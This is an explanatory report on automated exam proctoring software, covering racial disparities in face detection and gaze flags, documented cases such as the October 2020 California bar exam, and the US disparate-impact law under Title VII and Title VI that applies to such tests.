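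## What happens to a student who is flagged or locked out?

A false flag does little harm if the reviewer dismisses it and the student never hears about it. The software does more harm when it keeps a student out of the exam, interrupts the student's work or leads an instructor to suspect misconduct. Journalists and testing bodies have documented all three, but the effects on these students in later years are mostly unknown.

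### Students whom the software does not let in

In 2020, the law student Areeb Khan tried to sign in to a practice bar exam on Examplify, an ExamSoft program that can compare a candidate's face with a stored photograph. He received a message that the program could not identify his face because of poor lighting. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*, Khan added lights and then tried the bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment, but he could sign in only after days of exchanges with customer service. He lost time and sleep, but his chance to qualify was not affected because this was a practice exam.

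Khan suspected that the cause was his dark skin, while ExamSoft said its identification process was unbiased. One failed sign-in can't show who was right, and when Burgess and colleagues tested the recognition program in Examplify, they found no consistent gap between Black and white people.

Proctoring software would not let Amaya Ross, a Black student at Ohio State University, start a biology quiz because it could not detect her face. KQED's *How do you stop cheating students?* describes how she moved closer to the screen, walked around her dorm room and stood on a table to get nearer the ceiling light. The software detected her face only when she shone a flashlight on it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 158* dates the quiz to February 2021 and adds that she spent 45 minutes on these adjustments for a 30-minute quiz. Her lighter-skinned classmates did not seem to have the same problem,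 but they were also in different rooms with different lighting.

The effect of such a delay depends on how the exam is timed. If the timer starts only after the check, the student begins late and rattled but has the full time. If the exam closes at a fixed hour, every minute of troubleshooting reduces the time for answering questions, and a 45-minute delay would use up all of a 30-minute quiz.

Nobody appears to have published how many students get stuck at this stage. Studies of flags can easily miss them, because a student who never starts has no recording to flag. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, by Yoder-Himes and colleagues, reports a related gap in its Louisville data, where students with slow internet connections often had no video and so were left out of the analysis.

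The usual remedy is extra lighting, which proctoring companies recommend for students with darker skin, but this can create a new problem. Femi Yemi-Ese, a student at the University of Texas at Austin, described having a light beaming into his eyes for the entire exam while he tried not to look away, since that could seem like cheating.

### Interruptions during the exam

Students can still have difficulty after they get into the exam. If the instructor allows it, Respondus Monitor alerts them when it can't see their face and prompts them to respond. Yoder-Himes and colleagues point out that frequent alerts can seriously disrupt an already stressful exam.

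In the study, students with darker skin received an average of 4.79 "missing from frame" flags per exam, compared with 0.83 for students with lighter skin. If every flag came with an alert and each alert took half a minute, the average student with darker skin would lose about 2.4 minutes and the average student with lighter skin about 25 seconds. The half-minute is a guess, and the study did not measure lost time or compare exam scores. The alerts may also be spread unevenly, with some students getting none and a few getting dozens.

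Worrying about an interruption can also distract students. Some of the Black students in Vice's report on Proctorio feared that the test would close and lock them out if they moved out of perfect light.

Technical failures can also lead to accusations. Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay of the California bar exam in October 2020. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that he phoned for help twice, for 48 minutes and then for two hours. He submitted his unfinished answer because, he says, ExamSoft's support staff needed it for troubleshooting. In December he received a notice that he had broken the rules by using an electronic device during the test.

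Crashes also disrupted California's February 2025 bar exam, which ran on another vendor's platform, and the state went back to in-person testing that July.

### Access for people who cannot travel

Remote exams also let people take part who otherwise could not, because during the pandemic the alternative was often no exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes much of the US bar exam, offered a remote version to states that could not safely hold the exam in person, and NCBE (2020) judged the result "a success" overall. *State Bar California Releases Results October 2020 Bar Exam* reports that California tested 9,301 people that October, its largest group since 2013, and that 8,920 of them took the exam online. The pass rate of 60.7% was the highest in more than a decade, but the state had just lowered the passing score from 1440 to 1390, so the rate does not show that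 candidates did better at home.

Even after the pandemic, testing at home benefits people who care for relatives, have trouble travelling or live far from a test centre. Distance is still one of LSAC's grounds for allowing it.

But remote exams do not suit everyone. The State Bar of California opened six in-person sites in October 2020 for 380 examinees, some of whom needed disability accommodations that the bar could not provide remotely. In India, a parent and a former university official challenged a remotely proctored law school entrance exam because poorer applicants might lack a fast connection or an adequate computer. India's Supreme Court cancelled the exam in September 2020.

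The people who gain access may not be the same people who lose it, and a rise in total numbers can hide the losses. Universities can offer exams at home without accepting automated flags. A live proctor, such as LSAC provides, can at least talk to someone whose camera isn't working. California also found a way around the exam itself in November 2020, when it began granting provisional licences that let that year's law graduates start practising without taking the bar exam. It had approved nearly 600 by the end of the year.

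### From a flag to an accusation

Instructors make the final decision, but what they have been told about flags can affect it. Case Western Reserve University's *Student Guide to Honorlock* says that the software flags only students "engaging in unusual activity". An instructor who believes this will start the review assuming that the student did something unusual, even though the software may have flagged the student only because it lost their face in dim light.

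Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it with simulated flight tasks in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Volunteers who had a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid did worse at monitoring than volunteers who had none. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its advice even when other instruments contradicted it. An instructor reviewing proctored exams may similarly ignore cheating in a session with a low priority score, or see cheating that didn't happen in a session with a high one.

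The best evidence from proctoring itself comes from Duolingo's experiment with fake copying alerts, in which proctors following the original guidelines upheld half of the alerts. The sessions had already passed review, so the alerts probably changed many decisions. No comparable experiment seems to exist for university instructors. Instructors might be more careful because they know their students and have no quota of recordings to review, but most have no training in reviewing video and may already suspect certain students.

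The instructors' accounts from Louisville suggest that many accusations may never become formal cases. If an instructor lowers a grade without making a report, the student may never get a hearing.

Formal cases have a standard of proof. Many US colleges ask whether the student more likely than not broke the rules, a standard that lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A flag alone meets it only if more than half of flagged students cheated. With the earlier symbols, where $p$ is the share of students who cheat, $s$ the share of cheats whom the software flags and $f$ the false positive rate, this requires

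$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If 3% of students cheat, the software would have to flag cheaters more than 32 times as often as honest students for a flag alone to show that a student probably cheated. The ratio is 10 in the earlier example, which assumed that the software flags half of cheaters and 5% of honest students. If 30% cheat, a ratio of 2.4 is enough. Some bodies require "clear and convincing" evidence, which has no agreed percentage. If it means 75% certainty, the necessary ratios triple, to 97 and 7.

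An instructor who watches the recording may find stronger evidence, such as a phone reflected in a pair of glasses or a voice reading out answers. But if the video only shows the student looking down, it confirms that the software was right about the glance and adds little about why the student looked down.

### A student who looked down

Kashmir Hill's May 2022 New York Times article, *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met*, describes a case that depended on this distinction. A 17-year-old Black student was taking an online biology class at Broward College, a community college in Florida. After an exam in February, her professor told her that Honorlock had flagged her and that the video showed her frequently looking down and away from the screen before answering questions. The professor gave her a zero and referred the case to the dean of student affairs.

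The student met the dean and the professor by video and told them that she looks down to think, but they were not convinced. The college found her responsible for failing to comply with directions, so the zero remained and she received a warning on her record.

The New York Times reviewed a clip from the start of the exam. The student scrolls through four questions and appears to look down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds. The camera does not show whether she has a phone, notes or just a bare table in front of her.

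According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 301*, the college allegedly relied on Honorlock's flag. In Hill's account, people had a larger role, because a professor and a dean decided what the downward glances meant after the software drew attention to the recording. The student did look down, so the case is poor evidence that the software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, but it is better evidence of how much weight a college can put on a glance.

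Her explanation fits the experiment by Servais and colleagues, in which people often looked down while searching their memories, but this does not prove that she had no notes. The recording would look the same either way, so a student who looks down to think has no obvious way to prove her innocence.

### The California bar exam of October 2020

The California bar exam offers the fullest public account of what happens to flags, because the state disclosed numbers at each stage. The figures below combine the State Bar's count of online examinees with the counts in ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

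| Stage | Examinees | Share of online examinees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Sent a notice of a possible violation | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation affirmed by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |
| Still pending on that date | 6 | 0.07% |

Even if the State Bar affirmed all six pending cases, only 53 of the 3,190 flagged examinees, or 1.7%, would have a confirmed violation. That is not exactly the share who cheated, because someone can break an exam rule without cheating, as Dulaney was said to have done, and some cheats may have escaped because the State Bar required clear and convincing evidence. But the software evidently flagged a great many people against whom the State Bar could prove nothing.

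The notices cited reasons such as eyes intermittently out of the webcam's view, missing audio and absence from the computer. One notice quoted in Above the Law's *California Bar Exam Flagged a Third of Applicants as Cheating* (2020) said only that the examinee's eyes had been out of view "for a prolonged period of time". Megan Zavieh, a lawyer who represented 19 recipients, objected that people concentrating on an exam do not think about whether their eyes are visible. She described her clients as panicked.

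The State Bar said that staff reviewed the flagged videos before it sent the notices and that managers then reviewed the videos of everyone who had received one. But Erin Joyce, a former State Bar prosecutor who represented examinees, said it had sent notices without human review to save time. The drop from 3,190 flags to 432 notices suggests that people or software filtered the flags. However, 379 of the 432 recipients ended up with no finding against them, so this first filter was imprecise.

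Examinees had ten days to respond, though Joyce and Zavieh said that some notices were undated. Sanctions ranged from a warning to a score of zero for the whole exam. Examinees who disagreed with a decision could ask for a hearing and then appeal as far as the California Supreme Court, according to the State Bar's published guidance. Bloomberg Law reported that this right covered only what the State Bar called "disputable violations". Examinees who qualified could see the video, which is essential for anyone accused of moving their eyes.

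The State Bar withheld the scores of examinees who were contesting a decision and barred them from the February 2021 exam while their results were pending. A candidate facing a mild sanction therefore had a good reason to accept it, guilty or not. Law school deans asked the State Bar to let such candidates sit the next exam.

Other states handled the same month's exam differently. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees, or 0.25%, and had closed nine of those cases without action by the time the ABA Journal asked. Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to 1,116 remote examinees, and Tennessee held back six scores out of 677. California's rate of notices was about 19 times New York's rate of investigations, a gap that differences in cheating alone are unlikely to explain. Each state decided for itself which events to pursue, and ExamSoft, which supplied most of them, said it never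 decides what counts as a violation.

The published counts don't show whether remote monitoring produced more accusations than in-person proctoring would have. In Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating*, a State Bar official said she could not compare the figures with earlier exams because the State Bar had typically kept such information confidential. The counts also aren't broken down by race. They do show that human review can remove most of a large number of flags if reviewers have to meet a demanding standard, but a university instructor reviewing flags alone lacks a second reviewer's check and usually has a less demanding standard to meet.

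### Grades, records and careers

A zero on one exam can make a student fail the course. Suppose the exam counts for 30% of the final mark and the student averages 85 on everything else. The course mark is then 0.7 × 85 = 59.5, which is a fail at many US colleges. The student may have to pay to repeat the course and wait to take others that require it.

A failed course can also affect financial aid. To keep federal aid, US students must make satisfactory academic progress, which colleges measure by grades and by the share of attempted credits that students complete. A failed course counts as attempted but not completed. One failure rarely makes a student ineligible, but it can if the student is already near the minimum.

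More serious findings can lead to suspension or expulsion, and some universities mark the transcript, for example with a grade of XF for failure due to dishonesty. Lighter penalties can also affect later applications. US medical schools use a common application to ask about disciplinary action by a college, even when it did not interrupt the applicant's studies, and law schools ask similar questions. A student might therefore have to report a warning like the one in the Honorlock case years later, although it changes no grade.

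California's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020) warned that breaking an exam rule could lead to a negative moral character determination, which can keep a person from becoming a lawyer. The State Bar has not said whether any of the 47 people with affirmed violations received one.

A flagged international student may lose the right to stay in the country, because a student visa usually depends on continued enrolment. The Markup's *AI Detector Bias and Higher Ed Coverage* (2023) describes students who feared deportation and damage to their reputations after AI-writing detectors flagged their work. Proctoring software is a different tool, but a suspension has the same effect on a visa whichever tool led to it.

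In 2021 Dartmouth's medical school accused students of looking at course materials during exams, based on automated access logs from Canvas, its online learning system. The digital rights group EFF argued that such logs are far from concrete evidence of cheating and that the investigation had put the careers of more than twenty students in doubt. The school later dropped the charges. The case did not involve gaze analysis, so it supports only the general point that administrators can mistake a computer record for proof.

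The documented penalties for proctoring flags are mostly short-term, such as a zero, a warning or a withheld score. The privacy organisation EPIC cites a report about 200 students in Spain who failed their exams, but according to the report's headline, doubts remain about whether automated proctoring was to blame. Lost aid, rejected applications and ended careers are plausible consequences of a misconduct finding, and some have surely happened, but no one seems to have counted how often a gaze flag led to them.

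### Racial disparities after the flag

Unequal flagging can lead to even more unequal accusations if reviewers are also biased. If software flags honest students in one group twice as often as in another, and instructors are one and a half times as likely to report a flagged student from that group, the group's rate of false reports is three times as high. Careful reviewers could shrink the gap by dismissing false flags.

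Experiments with schoolteachers suggest that repeated misbehaviour can increase racial bias in discipline. For *Two Strikes* (2015), Okonofua and Eberhardt asked teachers to read about a pupil with a Black-sounding or white-sounding name who had misbehaved twice. After the second incident, teachers were more troubled by the pupil with the Black-sounding name and favoured harsher discipline. A list of flags also presents misconduct as repeated. But the experiments involved minor classroom offences by an imaginary child, and a professor judging a recording might respond differently.

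There is little evidence on college cheating cases. The Louisville study did not track accusations. Duolingo found that the nationality of test-takers and proctors can affect decisions, so universities' cases are worth checking for a similar effect. A university could do this from its own files by comparing how many flagged students of each race it accused and how many of those it cleared.

### Anxiety and performance

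Students often say that automated proctoring makes them anxious. In Surveillance U, a project that KQED describes, young people called it invasive and said it added to the strain of the exam. Such collections show what students experience but not how common those experiences are, because the people with the worst experiences have the most reason to contribute.

There is some evidence that anxiety also affects scores. In *21st Century Assessment* (2019), Woldeab and Brothen studied 631 students and found that those who were generally anxious about tests scored lower, especially under online proctoring. The proctor was a person watching through the webcam, so the result may not apply to software that works silently. In Karim and colleagues' experiment, more people withdrew from the proctored test than from the unproctored one. Some may have been planning to cheat, but others may have disliked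 being watched.

I would expect an alert during the exam to matter more than silent recording.

 Researchers could test this by switching the alerts on for a random half of a class, but no such trial seems to have appeared.

### The dispute over stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group, because they fear confirming it. Yoder-Himes and colleagues argue that telling students with dark skin to add lamps is such a reminder, and that it could lower their scores and eventually drive some of them out of higher education. They call stereotype threat one of the most robust and replicated phenomena in social psychology.

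That description no longer holds for effects on test scores, at least among women taking mathematics tests. *Registered Replication Report* repeated a well-known 2005 experiment in eight laboratories with 1,502 participants, using methods fixed in advance. The original experiment, with 45 women, found that stereotype threat lowered their scores by 0.82 standard deviations. The replication found a difference of 0.006. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2018) also found no overall effect, in a study of about 2,000 Dutch high school students.

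The evidence on race, which is closer to the Louisville argument, is less settled. Alston, Darity and colleagues gave students at a historically Black university in Texas 18 verbal questions from the GRE, a graduate admission test. Reminding students of their race made no significant difference to their scores, whether a white man or a Black woman ran the session. The researchers had suspected that such universities might protect students from the effect, so the result may not apply to a Black student in a mostly white class.

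Murphy defends the theory of stereotype threat in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the threat lowers scores only when the test is hard, the stakes are high and the situation brings the stereotype to mind, and that many failed replications did not meet these conditions. She also cites a meta-analysis in which the effects for race persisted while those for women in mathematics faded. Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on the theory and now doubts it, replies that its defenders have moved from explaining gaps in test scores to describing how people feel in uncomfortable situations.

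A much larger multi-laboratory study, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, may help. Its researchers plan to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 US sites. In *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans*, Warne and Larsen (2024) plan to combine the existing studies and check them for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

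A difficult exam during which the software repeatedly reports that it can't detect a Black student's face would meet Murphy's conditions better than most laboratory studies do. But nobody has tested whether such alerts lower scores through stereotype threat. Whether or not they do, the alerts can take time away from the exam and break the student's concentration.

### Do flagged students graduate?

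No published study appears to follow flagged students to graduation, or to compare later grades between students whom an instructor wrongly accused and similar students who were never accused. The claim that biased flags cause students to leave college is therefore a hypothesis.

Universities have the records to test whether being flagged makes students more likely to drop out, but simply comparing flagged students with the rest would be misleading. Students who find an exam hard probably look away more and are also more likely to drop out, so flagged students could graduate less often even if the flags had no effect. A fairer comparison would be between students whose suspicion scores fell just above the cut-off for review and those whose scores fell just below it. The two groups should be alike in most other respects, so if fewer of the reviewed students re-enrolled the next year, that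 would suggest the review had harmed them.

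## Why can a job applicant challenge a biased test without proving intent?

Employers use proctoring software in hiring tests, and a rejected applicant can bring a legal claim that a flagged student usually cannot. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars race discrimination in employment. Since 1971, US courts have applied it to neutral tests that exclude one racial group more than another, even when the employer did not intend to discriminate.

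### Griggs and the 1991 Act

Job applicants can challenge a biased test without proving intent because of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for jobs at a generating plant in North Carolina, although neither requirement measured the ability to do a particular job. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the justices still ruled for the Black workers because they read Title VII as covering "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a requirement only by showing that it was related to job performance.

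In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. Employers now had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was not good enough. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to such claims, sets out the resulting test:

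1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### A hiring test with gaze flags

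No court appears to have ruled on gaze flags in hiring. Suppose an employer gives applicants a remote programming test and rejects everyone the software flags for looking away. The software flags 5% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants.

The applicant would challenge the rule that anyone flagged is rejected. They have to separate its effect from that of the programming questions and the interviews, which may have racial disparities of their own. That could be difficult if the product combines gaze, sound and missing faces into one score with undisclosed weights. Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

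The applicant doesn't have to prove that the software misjudges Black applicants' gaze. Even if dim rooms or old webcams caused the gap, the rule would still reject three times as large a share of Black applicants.

### Why the four-fifths rule misses the gap

The best-known yardstick for disparate impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted jointly with other federal agencies. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule compares the people who pass, not the people who fail. In the example, 95% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants get past the flags:

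$$\frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.89$$

The ratio is above 0.8, so the rule is not triggered, although flags are three times as common among Black applicants. If $f_A$ is the flag rate in the group with fewer flags and $f_B$ the rate in the other group, the ratio falls below four fifths only when

$$f_B > 0.2 + 0.8f_A$$

If $f_A$ is 5%, the software would have to flag more than 24% of Black applicants to trigger the rule. If it flagged 1% of white applicants, it could flag 20% of Black applicants without triggering the rule. The rule was designed for tests that many people fail, so it is a poor check on software that rejects a small minority.

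The Guidelines allow for smaller differences to count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the software really flagged both groups at the same rate. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ applicants in the two groups and an overall flag rate of $f$, a common version calculates

$$z = \frac{f_B-f_A}{\sqrt{f(1-f)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

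Courts often look for a $z$ of about two or more, which chance would produce about 5% of the time or less.

| Applicants in each group | White applicants flagged | Black applicants flagged | $z$ | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 7.5 | Less than one in a trillion |

The pass ratio is 0.89 in every row. A small employer may have too little data to prove anything, but a large employer, or many applicants suing together, could easily have enough.

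The employer could still argue that a gap of ten percentage points is too small to matter in practice. A federal appeals court rejected that kind of argument in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about a hair test for cocaine. More than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, so the gap was far too small to trigger the four-fifths rule. The court held that the difference was enough to establish a disparate impact because it was statistically significant. The decision doesn't bind every court, but the test closely resembles gaze flagging, since the Boston officers also argued that it produced false positives.

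An employer might also reply that it hired a fair share of Black applicants in the end. Under the Guidelines, the agencies usually do not challenge the individual steps if the whole process shows no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence to a claim by applicants whom a discriminatory step excluded.

### The employer's defence and the alternatives

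The employer would probably defend the flags as a way to stop cheating, since a test score doesn't show an applicant's ability if someone else supplied the answers. That is a legitimate aim, but the employer would also need evidence that the people it rejects because of the flags cheated. Evidence that the programming questions predict job performance would not be enough, because a gaze flag does not measure programming.

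Such evidence is scarce. If, as in the earlier examples, 3% of each group cheats and the software flags half of the cheats, it correctly flags an average of 1.5 per 100 applicants in each group. It also flags an average of 3.5 honest applicants per 100 white applicants and 13.5 per 100 Black applicants, so 70% of the white applicants and 90% of the Black applicants rejected by this rule would be honest. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and a judge might still accept a crude safeguard, but these figures would be awkward to defend.

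Even if the defence succeeds, the applicant can propose an alternative. The employer could invite every flagged applicant to a short live interview about their answers, or to a supervised retest. Either could catch cheats at least as well as automatic rejection and would give honest applicants a second chance, though it would cost more. When the Boston case returned to the appeals court in 2016, the judges accepted that the hair test was job-related but let the officers pursue a similar alternative, which was to follow a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests.

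Having a person review the video is a weaker alternative because a recording often doesn't show why an applicant looked away, and reviewers can uphold false alerts, as Duolingo's proctors did.

### Exams that Title VII does not cover

Title VII applies only to employment. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Scott notes that the laws the agency enforces generally cover employers with at least 15 employees, along with most unions and employment agencies. A university giving a biology exam is not acting as its students' employer, so the students must rely on other laws, chiefly Title VI, which covers federally funded education. If the same university used the same software to select paid laboratory assistants, Title VII would apply to that test.

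People must pass licensing exams to work in some professions, but courts have mostly held that Title VII doesn't cover these exams either. In *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), a federal appeals court rejected a Title VII challenge to Georgia's bar exam because the examiners were not the candidates' employer. Other appeals courts later reached the same result for state boards that license dentists and veterinarians. By this reasoning, the people whom software flagged in California's 2020 bar exam could not have sued the State Bar under Title VII.

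Tests for schoolteachers have been a partial exception. In 2000, a federal appeals court allowed a Title VII claim against California over its teaching test because the state had so much control over local public schools. The court still upheld the test. In *Gulino v. New York State Education Department* (2006), another appeals court dismissed the claim against the state but allowed one against New York City's school board, which employed the teachers and relied on the state's test. An employer can therefore be liable for using a test that someone else wrote.

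### When the vendor can be liable

In SHRM's *Clearing Up Misconceptions About the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, a specialist gives the traditional view that the employer is liable for unlawful use of an exam and the company that sold it is not. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, is testing that view. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, identifies as having anxiety and depression. Employers using Workday's recruitment software repeatedly rejected his applications, and he sued Workday rather than the employers.

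Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent because employers had allegedly given its software part of their traditional job of screening out candidates. The EEOC supported this theory, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law proceed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that this law can make an agent directly liable for its own discrimination when it performs hiring functions for an employer.

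These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, from 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, and Workday wants the judge to break up that group. It also opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says could include millions of applicants. The judge has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

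Workday mainly argues that its customers switch on the features, configure them and decide whom to reject. It adds that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. An applicant rejected after a proctored test could face the same problem, because a standard rejection email doesn't show whether a flag played any part.

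If the agent theory survives, a proctoring company's risk would depend on how much of the decision its software makes. A product that ends the test or rejects the candidate resembles the screening that Mobley alleges. A company that only marks moments in a recording, and leaves the settings and the decision to the employer, has a better defence. Vendors' claim that humans make the final decision therefore helps them legally, as long as it is true in practice.

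### What the federal government has stopped doing

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal Title VII, but it can direct the agencies that enforce it. That September, the EEOC announced it would end its disparate-impact investigations. The agency had also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring algorithms, which it had cited when it backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

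In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that discarding the results violated Title VII.

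The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under its reading, an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Preventing cheating would almost certainly qualify as such a purpose, so most claims about gaze flags would fail. The office also wants applicants to prove that the practice itself, not "external factors", caused the disparity. An employer could argue that poor lighting in applicants' homes is an external factor.

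Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies dispute this reading, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They object that it relies on an opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and that it ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII. The majority allowed an employer to consider race to avoid disparate-impact liability if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

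The concern about racial balancing also applies less to gaze flags than to a promotion exam. An employer that drops the flags because they led it to reject honest people has a reason unrelated to race. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer would be wise to document the flags' errors as well as the racial disparity.

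The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still be liable, and the law firm Nixon Peabody says private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can sue after receiving a right-to-sue notice even if the agency never investigated. A court can then order the employer to stop the practice, hire the applicant and pay lost wages. It can award punitive damages and damages for distress only for intentional discrimination, so a single applicant may struggle to find a lawyer.

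The main effect of the EEOC's withdrawal is that applicants will find it harder to get evidence. The agency could demand an employer's data at no cost to the applicant, who now has to sue to obtain it. Under the Guidelines, employers are also supposed to keep records of how their tests affect each racial group. The EEOC plans to rescind at least the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports a projected effective date of January 2027. Losing the four-fifths rule would hardly hurt an applicant challenging gaze flags, since the rule tends to miss racial disparities in them anyway. But if employers also stop recording pass rates by race, an applicant may be unable to show that the software flagged one group more than another.

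## What can a student claim under federal race discrimination law?

A student's main protection against race discrimination is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Students can sue under Title VI over intentional discrimination, but since 2001 they have not been able to sue over disparate impact. They could still ask the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) to act against it until July 2026, when the department repealed the disparate-impact rules that OCR had enforced.

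### Whom Title VI binds

Title VI bars discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. Legal Aid at Work's *How to File a Complaint* explains that these programmes include all public schools and most public and private colleges.

Title VI can cover a college even if the college takes no money directly from the government. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal grants to a college's students counted as assistance to the college. The case concerned Title IX, the parallel law on sex discrimination, and the Court applied it only to the college's financial aid programme. Congress then extended Title VI and similar laws to whole institutions, so a biology department has to comply even if its own budget contains no federal money.

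Title VI usually does not apply to the company that sells the proctoring software. In *NCAA v. Smith* (1999), a Title IX case, the Supreme Court held that a college sports association did not become a recipient of federal assistance by collecting dues from colleges that received it. A vendor that collects licence fees from such colleges is in much the same position, unless it also receives a federal grant of its own. But a university can't avoid its duties by outsourcing, because the Title VI regulations also cover discrimination through "contractual or other arrangements".

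Title VI does not cover a private testing company that receives no federal assistance, even if universities rely on its scores. It also protects only a "person in the United States", so an online student who takes the exam from another country may have no claim.

### *Alexander v. Sandoval*

A 2001 Supreme Court ruling keeps most complaints about proctoring software out of court. Alabama gave its driving licence exam only in English, and Martha Sandoval argued that this had a discriminatory effect on people born abroad. She relied on a Justice Department regulation that barred federally funded bodies from using methods with such effects. Two lower courts agreed with her, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she had no right to sue.

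The majority reasoned that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that people may sue to enforce that prohibition. The regulation also forbade conduct that Title VI permits, so the right to enforce the statute did not include a right to enforce the regulation. The majority found no sign that Congress had created a separate right to enforce the regulation. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulation was valid.

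This left federal agencies with rules that only they could enforce. Some plaintiffs tried to get around the decision by suing under Section 1983, which lets people sue state officials for violating federal rights. Justice Stevens had suggested this route in his dissent, but federal appeals courts rejected it in *South Camden Citizens in Action* (2001) and *Save Our Valley* (2003).

Yarrell (2023) proposes asking the Supreme Court to overturn *Sandoval* so that parents can challenge unequal education policies themselves. Overturning it would no longer be enough, because since July 2026 the Education Department has had no disparate-impact rule for parents to enforce. A court would also have to restore the rule, or read Title VI itself as covering unintended effects.

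### How OCR analysed complaints about effects

A student could complain to OCR without a lawyer and without evidence of discriminatory intent. According to Nixon Peabody, OCR could investigate whether a policy disproportionately affected students of a particular race. If the policy did, the institution had to justify it as necessary and show that no available alternative was less discriminatory. This test resembled the one under Title VII but was more favourable to the complainant, because under Title VII a job applicant has to identify the alternative.

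A disparity alone did not establish a violation. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) interviewed Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's Office for Civil Rights under Presidents Obama and Biden. She said that under Obama the office used disparate-impact findings to reach agreements with some school districts over discipline, but found no unjustified impact in other cases.

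OCR usually sought a written agreement to change the policy. If an institution refused to agree, the department could begin proceedings to withdraw the institution's federal funding or refer the case to the Justice Department. A student could get a grade corrected through such an agreement, but OCR did not award damages, as a court can.

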